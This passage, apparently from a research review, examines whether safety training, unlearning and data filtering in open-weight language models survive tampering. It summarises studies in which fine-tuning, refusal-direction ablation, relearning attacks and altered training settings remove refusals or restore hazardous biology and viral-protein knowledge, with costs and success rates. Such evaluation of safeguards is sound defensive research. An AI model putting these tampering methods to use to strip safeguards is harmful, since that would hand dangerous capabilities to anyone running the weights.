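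Hsiung and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B contradict rebound, since the versions trained on the most safety data were also the safest after harmful fine-tuning. A difference in data may partly explain the conflict. The rebound experiment took both its safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails collection, and according to the similarity account, this overlap would make safety wear away faster.

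Rebound could explain only part of one set of results for Gemma-2-9B. After harmful fine-tuning, the versions with 1,000 safety examples were 49% to 54% harmful, while those with 5,000 or more were 85% to 90% harmful. But the version with no safety data reached 86%, which rebound cannot explain. The fine-tuning may not have worked well on the three versions with 1,000 examples. Since the paper reports no search for more damaging fine-tuning settings, low harmfulness after an attack is weak evidence of resistance.

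### Safety training that begins in pretraining

Developers can also build safety into the text that a model first learns from. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text, then gave all of them instruction training that included refusals. The paper reports that all the models had near-zero compliance with harmful requests at that point. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again.

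| Pretraining text | Compliance after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with cautions and context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on harmful text | 20.0% |

These differences are much larger than those from choosing safety examples by similarity. However, the starting scores were probably not quite equal. The paper also reports that compliance nearly quadrupled in the models with standard pretraining, which would put the unfiltered model's starting rate near 10%. A starting gap of a few points could not account for the whole final spread, but it may have partly predicted it.

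Pretraining on only the safest text made the model slightly worse at refusing after benign fine-tuning, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. (Filtering out dangerous knowledge so that a model cannot supply it is a separate approach.) Maini and colleagues reduced compliance to about 8% by also inserting a warning tag into harmful pretraining text. The tag lets a special decoding method drop candidate answers likely to lead to harm, but anyone who runs the weights can switch that method off.

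The timing of safety training matters as well as its content. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kind of model and began pretraining with only safe text. They added the rewritten text and refusals from the outset, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary decoding, the model that got them after 20% was the safest after fine-tuning on mathematics, even though it had seen less safety material than the one that got them from the outset. Before that fine-tuning, the instruction-trained models had also been safest with a delayed start, so here the earlier scores roughly predicted the later ones.

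### The same variants under refusal ablation

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested refusal ablation on six of the 1.7-billion-parameter variants from *Safety Pretraining*. They gave each variant 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, then ablated a single direction in its activations and gave it the same requests again. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

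Before ablation, the variant trained on the safest text plus rewritten harmful text refused the most harmful requests, but ablation removed many of those refusals. Adding either refusal dialogues or warning tags to its pretraining reduced the number of refusals it lost, and the variant with both lost the fewest and still refused most harmful requests. The unfiltered and safest-text-only variants also lost refusals. The variant with the highest baseline therefore did not stay at the top, because it was easier to tamper with than some that had started slightly lower.

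The evidence for the reversal is only suggestive. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the variant that refused most often before ablation may not have been the safest. Chance is less likely to explain the larger drops in refusal after ablation, but the paper gives no error bars. The variants also differ in more than pretraining, since Maini and colleagues gave the tagged models some tagged examples in later training.

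A single edit without a search is also a weak attack. In the same study, the edit removed none of Qwen3-14B's refusals, whereas Young's searches removed most refusals from two larger Qwen models. A variant that kept its refusals may have been hard to tamper with, or the edit may have missed the relevant signal.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety training is fragile when it teaches only refusal and more durable when it combines several signals. They did not test the first claim directly, because none of their variants added refusal dialogues alone. The second fits the fine-tuning results of Maini and colleagues, in which the richer recipes also held up better. Broadly the same training was therefore more durable under two quite different kinds of tampering.

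### Training objectives and prompt attacks

Researchers can also keep the examples the same and change the *objective*, the formula that training optimises. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the choice of safety-training method changes how a model computes refusal internally. That choice could therefore plausibly affect resistance to tampering as well.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with several methods that steer a model's internal activations. DPO had the lowest rate of successful attacks in most settings, both before and after benign fine-tuning, which is some evidence that baseline scores are a guide to scores after tampering. Under one jailbreak, the attack success rate rose less on average after fine-tuning with Flow, one of the steering methods, than with DPO, though not consistently across settings. Flow could therefore look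 more robust to someone who measured only the change.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) varied the later fine-tuning instead of the original safety training. The study fine-tuned finished models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for benign tasks with six objectives, then tried five jailbreak prompts on each. After a small amount of training, the objective made little difference. After more training on mathematics, Llama was most vulnerable with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, and least vulnerable with ORPO, which combines ordinary training with a comparison between good and bad answers. With the largest amount of training, 8.7% of attacks on the ORPO model succeeded, but it solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. The model trained with *inoculation prompting*, which asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model doesn't learn it as a default,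 solved 73.5% of the problems, and 9.3% of attacks on it succeeded.

ORPO's advantage is smaller when results are averaged over all amounts of training. On mathematics, its average attack success rate was 6.8%, against 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 11.5% for an objective that penalises drifting from the original model. On the other three tasks, the averages for all six objectives lay between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, ORPO also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so its advantage may come partly from this extra safety training.

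These scores measure the jailbreak robustness of models after benign fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on harmful data or apply refusal ablation, so a low score on their test doesn't show that refusals would be hard to remove on purpose. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) illustrates that a model can have high baseline refusal but little resistance to fine-tuning. One version of Gemma-2-9B refused 90% of harmful requests even when the attacker had written a long opening for its answer. After a short period of benign fine-tuning, it refused 10%.

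A company that fine-tunes models for customers can still choose the objective that best preserves refusals, because it runs the training. With open weights, the person modifying the model chooses the objective.

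## Unlearned knowledge and how fast it returns

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to answer, so researchers measure it differently from refusal. The baseline is the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, usually WMDP-bio, where a lower score is safer. Resistance is how slowly that score rises with further training, or how low it stays after a fixed amount of training.

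Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP-bio. Models usually score between 60% and 70% before unlearning, and a return to the original score indicates roughly full recovery. A model that scores 25% after unlearning may still know the answers without showing it.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer (1948), then the weights would look just the same, apart from random variation in training, in a world where the answer was 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) the weights after it. The information is gone if

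*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If *I* is above zero and the model still answers wrongly, the knowledge is hidden. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate *I* for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They divide the unlearned facts into five groups that give no clues to one another, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Correct answers beyond the level of guessing must then come from something still in the weights. Their measure is

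recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on facts the model had learned in pretraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing earns some credit. If the original model scores 60% and guessing scores 25%, a model that knows nothing has a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A rate of 88% then means that the model regained about four fifths of its original accuracy above guessing.

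The result differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing. Unlearning tests that use newly taught fictional facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on older knowledge.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, deliberately made the baselines equal. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle.

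When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which improved at about the same rate. A second experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same pattern. The models had almost the same outputs before fine-tuning, so no test of those outputs could have predicted the difference. The language models had only 100 million parameters, and a whole language is much more to forget than a few facts about pathogens, but the experiment isolates the question better than any comparison of released models.

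The oracle also provides a baseline for relearning time, because it shows how long a model without the knowledge takes to learn it. As Deeb and Roger point out, the number of steps a model needs to recover does not by itself show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, since even a model that lacks the knowledge can learn it.

Copying also works with ordinary unlearning. When Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one, the copy relearned more slowly than the model it imitated. Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by the same kind of imitation:

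damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise

Setting *α* = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while *α* = *β* = 1 resets it completely. More damage takes more compute to repair but slows relearning. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

### The first relearning studies

Three groups, including Deeb and Roger, showed in 2024 that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. In another of these studies, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) taught a Llama model the Harry Potter novels and then had it unlearn them. Fine-tuning the model on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger was enough for it to name her again. This kind of attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, but longer unlearning made the model somewhat more resistant. *Rethinking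 Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sharing a topic with the unlearned text plays only a limited part in such recoveries, and that similar sentence structure matters more.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, which they used to train the same model to refuse questions on the same subjects. They scored whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so it could not avoid answering by refusing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

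| Protection | WMDP-bio before tampering | WMDP-bio after fine-tuning on five examples | MMLU before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.3 | 49.7 |

The three protected models started within 2 points of one another and ended 15 points apart. The refusal-trained model had the lowest starting score and finished between the two unlearned ones, which suggests that unlearning and refusal training were more similar than one would expect from their names. NPO's advantage shrank with more training data. Training on a thousand examples unrelated to the removed knowledge fully restored all three models.

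Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the models' intermediate layers, but the results did not correctly rank the protections by how easily they could be undone. They got only 31.8% from the RMU model, the lowest of the three, yet RMU was the easiest protection to undo.

### Eight methods, 65 models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training. Adding a published TAR model brought the total to 65 models. Of their eleven attacks, five change only the prompt and six tamper with the model itself. Two of those six disturb the model's internal values, one deletes some of its weights and three fine-tune it.

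To compare the methods before any attack, they calculate an unlearning score:

unlearning score = [(*K*₀ − *K*₁) − (*G*₀ − *G*₁)] / (*K*₀ − 0.25)

Here *K* is accuracy on WMDP-bio, *G* is general ability, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the original and the unlearned model. General ability is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench counts for half because it requires written answers, so it can show when a model can no longer write. The original model scores 0. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability.

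Representation rerouting (RR) reduced hazardous knowledge from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR reduced hazardous knowledge almost as much, but it also reduced general ability to 0.27, so its score is only 0.09.

The next table shows the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. MT-Bench is on a scale from 0 to 1.

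| Method | WMDP-bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
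| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Across the eight methods, the correlation between scores before and after tampering is about −0.16. It would be positive if lower baseline scores predicted greater resistance. ELM had the lowest starting score and the highest final one, equal to that of the tampered original model. TAR started near the middle and ended far below the others, but it could barely write fluently.

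That correlation supports no conclusion. With eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.61, and leaving out TAR alone moves the estimate to −0.30. The way the models were selected also makes a link harder to find. The unlearning score is higher when accuracy on WMDP-bio is lower, so picking the best version of each method yields models that all start near the level of guessing. Their starting scores span 8 points, while their final scores span 35. The table does show that a starting score near 0.25 is compatible with nearly complete recovery.

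The unlearning score did not reliably predict resistance either. RR and ELM had the highest unlearning scores, and fine-tuning brought them back to 0.66 and 0.71. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps, and one step was enough to raise WMDP-bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Unlearned knowledge can also return slowly because the attack was weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that some delayed relearning, but only when the attacker changed the weights in small steps. None prevented relearning when the attacker searched a wide enough range of step sizes.

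Low recovery can also mean, as with TAR, that the model is too damaged to answer. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed the internals of eleven Llama-3.1-8B models, separately for the removed subject and for general material. Models that had changed a lot on general material recovered little because they had already collapsed. Overall, the more a model had changed on the removed subject, the more it recovered, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of that correlation follows from defining recovery as the gain over the score after unlearning, since a model that lost no knowledge has none to recover.

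### Vulnerability to prompts and to tampering

The best evidence that different kinds of robustness are correlated comes from the full set of 65 models. Che and colleagues measured how much each of eleven attacks raised each model's WMDP-bio accuracy, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of the attacks' results that reproduce most of the variation in the data. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses of similar size, three combinations would have accounted for much less.

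The models' weaknesses overlap, so a tester can learn about one attack from another. Results under prompt attacks correlated with results under milder forms of tampering, namely disturbing internal values, deleting weights and fine-tuning on benign text. Che and colleagues used a model's results under four other attacks to predict its worst result under prompt attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

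The researchers also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Benign fine-tuning and deleting weights still predicted its success, though less well. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the AISI attack on 60 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the five published prompt attacks on 64.

This is a real link between jailbreak robustness and tamper resistance, but it doesn't involve the baseline. Every entry in the grid is a gain over the model's own starting score, so the analysis compares only how models respond to different attacks. A tester can't use these correlations to predict whether a model that starts at 0.24 will recover faster than one that starts at 0.32, and has to attack both models to find out.

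Subtracting the same starting score from both results can also create a correlation. If a model's starting score, its score after a prompt attack and its score after tampering were unrelated numbers with equal spread, the two gains would still correlate at 0.5. The effect is small among thoroughly unlearned models, whose starting scores barely differ, and larger among versions saved early in training. The weighting reduces but doesn't remove the influence of those early versions. Versions saved from the same training run are also not independent, so Che and colleagues don't treat their *p*-values as formal tests.

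The link is weakest for harmful fine-tuning, where it would matter most because this attack recovered the most knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning stood apart from the other attacks in the analysis, and even its two variants affected different models. The gap between prompt attacks and tampering attacks can be large. The best prompt attack raised RR's score by 2 points, and the best tampering attack raised it by 40.

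Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine finished models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using StrongREJECT to measure refusal. Developers had trained eight of the models to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with everything. Tampering worked against all eight safety-trained models. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high figure is less surprising here because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways. Tampering success correlated with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack run by the company Haize Labs, but not clearly with the success of ordinary prompt attacks. However, the ninth model had almost no safeguards to remove, and one such model in a group of nine can considerably strengthen or weaken a correlation.

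### Knowledge the model never learned

If hidden knowledge returns quickly, the obvious alternative is to keep it out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some were trained on unfiltered text. For others, the researchers removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier, a small model, to check the flagged documents in the final phase. The classifier identified many as harmless, so this version removed only 5.0% of documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did about as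 well as unfiltered ones on subjects outside biology.

Measuring what a model doesn't know required a better test, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, far above random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

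The filtered models initially scored about the same as unfiltered models that had received *circuit breaking* (RR in Che and colleagues' table). The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored slightly lower on the other version, where they did no better than chance. These scores gave no reason to expect that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text would affect the two groups differently. After that fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores stayed where they were.

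O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text close to the removed material, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. The test ended at about 10,000 steps, so it does not show exactly how much training it would take to overcome the resistance. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) later treats the same figures as roughly the training needed to recover the lost performance.

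This is strong resistance by the standards of unlearning, but it is inexpensive to overcome. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training text, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset could take more expertise to assemble. Nobody yet knows how good the text would need to be.

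The filtered models could still answer questions well about material they had not learned if the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the passage with the question.

These results come from deliberately weak models. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-bio, so there was less knowledge to withhold than in a leading model. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions.

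Filtering training data may also be the wrong way to protect refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, those trained on filtered text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than those trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove, but that a model can pick up a general tendency to comply or be abusive without any particular document. If so, we can learn little about how to make refusals last from the resistance of the filtered biology models.

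### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and several have left viral data out of training as a safeguard. Scale, an AI company, and its academic and non-profit partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of Evo 2, a genome model filtered in this way, and that common techniques can recover it. But it is hard to say how much knowledge the filtering removed, or how much came back, without an unfiltered version of the same model.

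Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, the broader filters clearly reduced performance on viral proteins. For instance, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 on average. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Filtering also had more effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones.

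Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored average performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost between $47 and $79. The models lost a little of their ability on other proteins, though far less than they regained on viral ones. On October 26, 2026, AISI called filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The study used one training run for each model, and its cost figures exclude finding the data, most of which is public in this field. Its tests measure skill at prediction, and nobody has established how that skill translates into risk.

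These models started without the excluded knowledge and still acquired it with little training. Quick recovery therefore does not prove that knowledge was hidden rather than absent. How long recovery takes depends on how much there is to learn and whether good data is available.

Recovery took more computation in larger models, where filtering had also lowered performance more, so the two properties rose together. Recovering general performance on viral sequences took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Part of this increase is because the larger model needs 4.1 times as many calculations per token, so the two models may have needed about the same amount of data.

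Within a single model, a larger initial loss did not mean a slower recovery. At 650 million parameters, performance on the group of viral proteins that filtering had affected most was back to normal by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. A group that filtering had affected less took at least about seven times as long.

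## Training meant to resist tampering

Ordinary refusal training and unlearning reward a model for how it behaves as released, while a newer group of methods rewards it for how it behaves after someone has tampered with it. If these methods worked as intended, they would raise resistance without changing baseline refusal or general ability, and a developer could set each property separately. The best known of them, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), makes some fine-tuning attacks less reliable, but it also makes models much less capable. Two published versions also refused ordinary harmful requests less often than the model they started from.

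### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a procedure in two stages. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering at all. For hazardous knowledge, TAR's developers used a form of unlearning that turns the model's internal representations of dangerous text into random patterns. For refusal, they started from a model that Meta had already trained to refuse. The second stage repeats the following loop, 750 times for knowledge and 100 times for refusal:

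1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the tampered copy is.
3. Estimate which change to the original model's weights would have left the tampered copy safer.
4. Estimate which change would best preserve the original's performance on harmless text, and apply both changes to the original.

In symbols, the loop looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

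λ₁ × average Harm(attack(*θ*)) + λ₂ × Damage(*θ*)

The average is over the simulated attacks. *Damage* is the sum of the model's error in predicting the next word of harmless text and the distance between its internal activations on that text and those it had before the loop began. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For knowledge, the developers weighted harm four times as heavily as damage, but for refusal only a tenth as heavily.

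The formula measures harm only in the tampered copy. It doesn't directly reward the original model for refusing, so baseline refusal can rise or fall during resistance training.

The change in step 3 is hard to estimate because an exact answer requires working out how a small shift in the original weights carries through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to each weight, so that any change that would improve the copy should also improve the original. A model with a single weight shows how rough this approximation is. If each step of the attack closes a tenth of the distance to the attacker's target, two copies that start 1 unit apart end up 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001, units apart, but the approximation assumes they are still 1 unit apart. The example also suggests why resistance is hard to train, since enough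 fine-tuning can remove almost any difference between the starting weights.

The developers found that the results depended heavily on how they measured harm. They first rewarded the original model whenever the attacker's training error went up. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the tampered copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, and the attacker's error stayed high through all 64 steps. For refusal, they used DPO, rewarding the copy for preferring refusals to harmful answers.

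### The claims of 2024

According to the paper's abstract, attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". TAR's developers tested the knowledge version against up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, most 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. The table compares TAR with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages, and 25 is the score expected from guessing.

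| Subject | Protection | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | Average after attacks | MMLU, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Biology | RMU | 31.2 | 57.7 | 65.8 |
| Biology | TAR | 24.0 | 31.3 | 54.9 |
| Chemistry | None | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 27.5 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 29.2 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
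| Cybersecurity | RMU | 29.5 | 39.9 | 66.8 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 26.3 | 29.5 | 55.8 |

The chemistry results are the most direct evidence on whether the baseline predicts resistance. TAR did slightly worse than RMU before tampering and 17 points better after it. Taken at face value, this means a developer can greatly increase resistance without improving the baseline. However, TAR also reduced ability more, lowering MMLU scores by 10 to 12 points, compared with less than 2 for RMU.

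The refusal version did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR.) Its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The knowledge results already called for caution, because the developers reported that two of the 28 attacks succeeded. Both trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning. Such failures barely change an average over 28 attacks. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%, even though either of the two would restore the knowledge.

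During one 1,000-step attack on the biology version, the attacker's training error never fell below 7. At that level, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,100 equally likely words. A model that lacked only biology knowledge would still predict everyday English far better. The safeguard seems to have worked at least partly by damaging the fine-tuned model's general ability to predict text.

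### How the retests changed the verdict

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 study of fine-tuning, and a team from Princeton and Google retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. The team attacked the models that the developers had published, using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack the developers claim both defences resist.

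Repeating the developers' own attacks changed the result. TAR's developers reported that two of three attacks on the biology version failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on WMDP-bio back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported real results, but from too few runs. An attack with a 30% chance of success will usually fail in a single test, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

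RepNoise failed in the same way. In its developers' tests, a model defended with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat in two of the three settings they tried.

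Other small changes made the attacks succeed more consistently. Replacing the developers' own training code with a standard, widely used program helped against both defences, and a slightly different training schedule helped against TAR. Qi and colleagues chose that schedule after finding that the first few steps of fine-tuning a TAR model changed its weights enormously, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Once they avoided this, the model recovered most of its knowledge nearly every time. TAR's developers had changed their measure of harm to prevent such large early changes, but the finished model still appears to have relied on them.

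The baseline was also unreliable. The first published biology version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-bio in the standard test, which takes the model's choice of letter directly. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. The standard test had therefore missed much of the biology knowledge that remained in the model before any tampering. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that they had accidentally included biology text in the data meant to preserve general ability, and they released a corrected version that does not have this weakness.

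Neither defence had removed the information it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on material it was meant to retain largely restored the biology knowledge that TAR had targeted.

These results weaken the conclusion that the chemistry figures seemed to support. Fine-tuning attacks did fail more often on a model trained with TAR than on an ordinary model, but the difference was much smaller than the averages suggested, and it depended on details that an attacker can change.

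### Less ability and fewer refusals

The developers had measured TAR's effect on ability mainly with MMLU, where the losses are comparatively mild. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests. In the first five rows of the table, higher scores are better. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, so lower is safer.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
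|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU questions only require choosing among four options, so the test can miss a model's inability to write out an answer. On GSM8K, where the model has to work through a problem, it lost almost all of its accuracy. Qi and colleagues traced the losses to nonsensical output. The corrected version also tended to produce garbled text when asked harmless questions about biology, such as what microbiology is. They used an older model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the answers were. On a scale where higher means less fluent, the undefended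 model scored 3.8, the first version of TAR 5.0 and the corrected version 16.4. Correcting the unlearning therefore made the model worse at related harmless subjects.

The last two rows show that training meant to restrict dangerous biology knowledge lowered baseline refusal, making both versions more willing to help with other harmful requests, which people might not expect from a safety method. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training partly erased Meta's refusal training, much as benign fine-tuning does. The true drop in refusal may be larger than the SORRY-Bench figures show, because that benchmark counts gibberish as refusal and TAR's models produce a lot of it.

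A model's resistance to tampering on one subject can therefore change independently of its refusal on other subjects, and the two can even move in opposite directions. From the SORRY-Bench scores alone, a reader would have guessed that TAR was the easier model to tamper with.

### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

*Circuit breaking*, also called representation rerouting (RR), changes how a model represents harmful material without simulating any attack on the weights. The developer runs harmful prompts through the original model and records its internal activations, then trains a copy until its activations on the same prompts point in unrelated directions. On harmless prompts, the copy learns to keep its old activations. The aim is to stop the model from continuing coherently once it starts to produce something harmful, however the prompt was worded. This works reasonably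 well against jailbreaks and reduces ability only slightly. In the TAR paper's tests, the RR model scored 8.0 on MT-Bench, against 8.1 for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But circuit breaking apparently does not improve tamper resistance. After the same five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded against the RR model 84.8% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than against the ordinary one.

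*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) comes closer to simulating tampering. Ordinary adversarial training finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. LAT does the same with small disturbances to the model's internal activations. These disturbances are meant to stand in for many kinds of attack, including unforeseen ones. But fine-tuning changes the weights over many steps, and the result can be very different from anything a small disturbance imitates. TamperTest found that its LAT model had only a negligible advantage over an undefended one, and in Che and colleagues' experiments, adding LAT to RMU did not reduce how much knowledge came back.

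### Defended models in TamperBench

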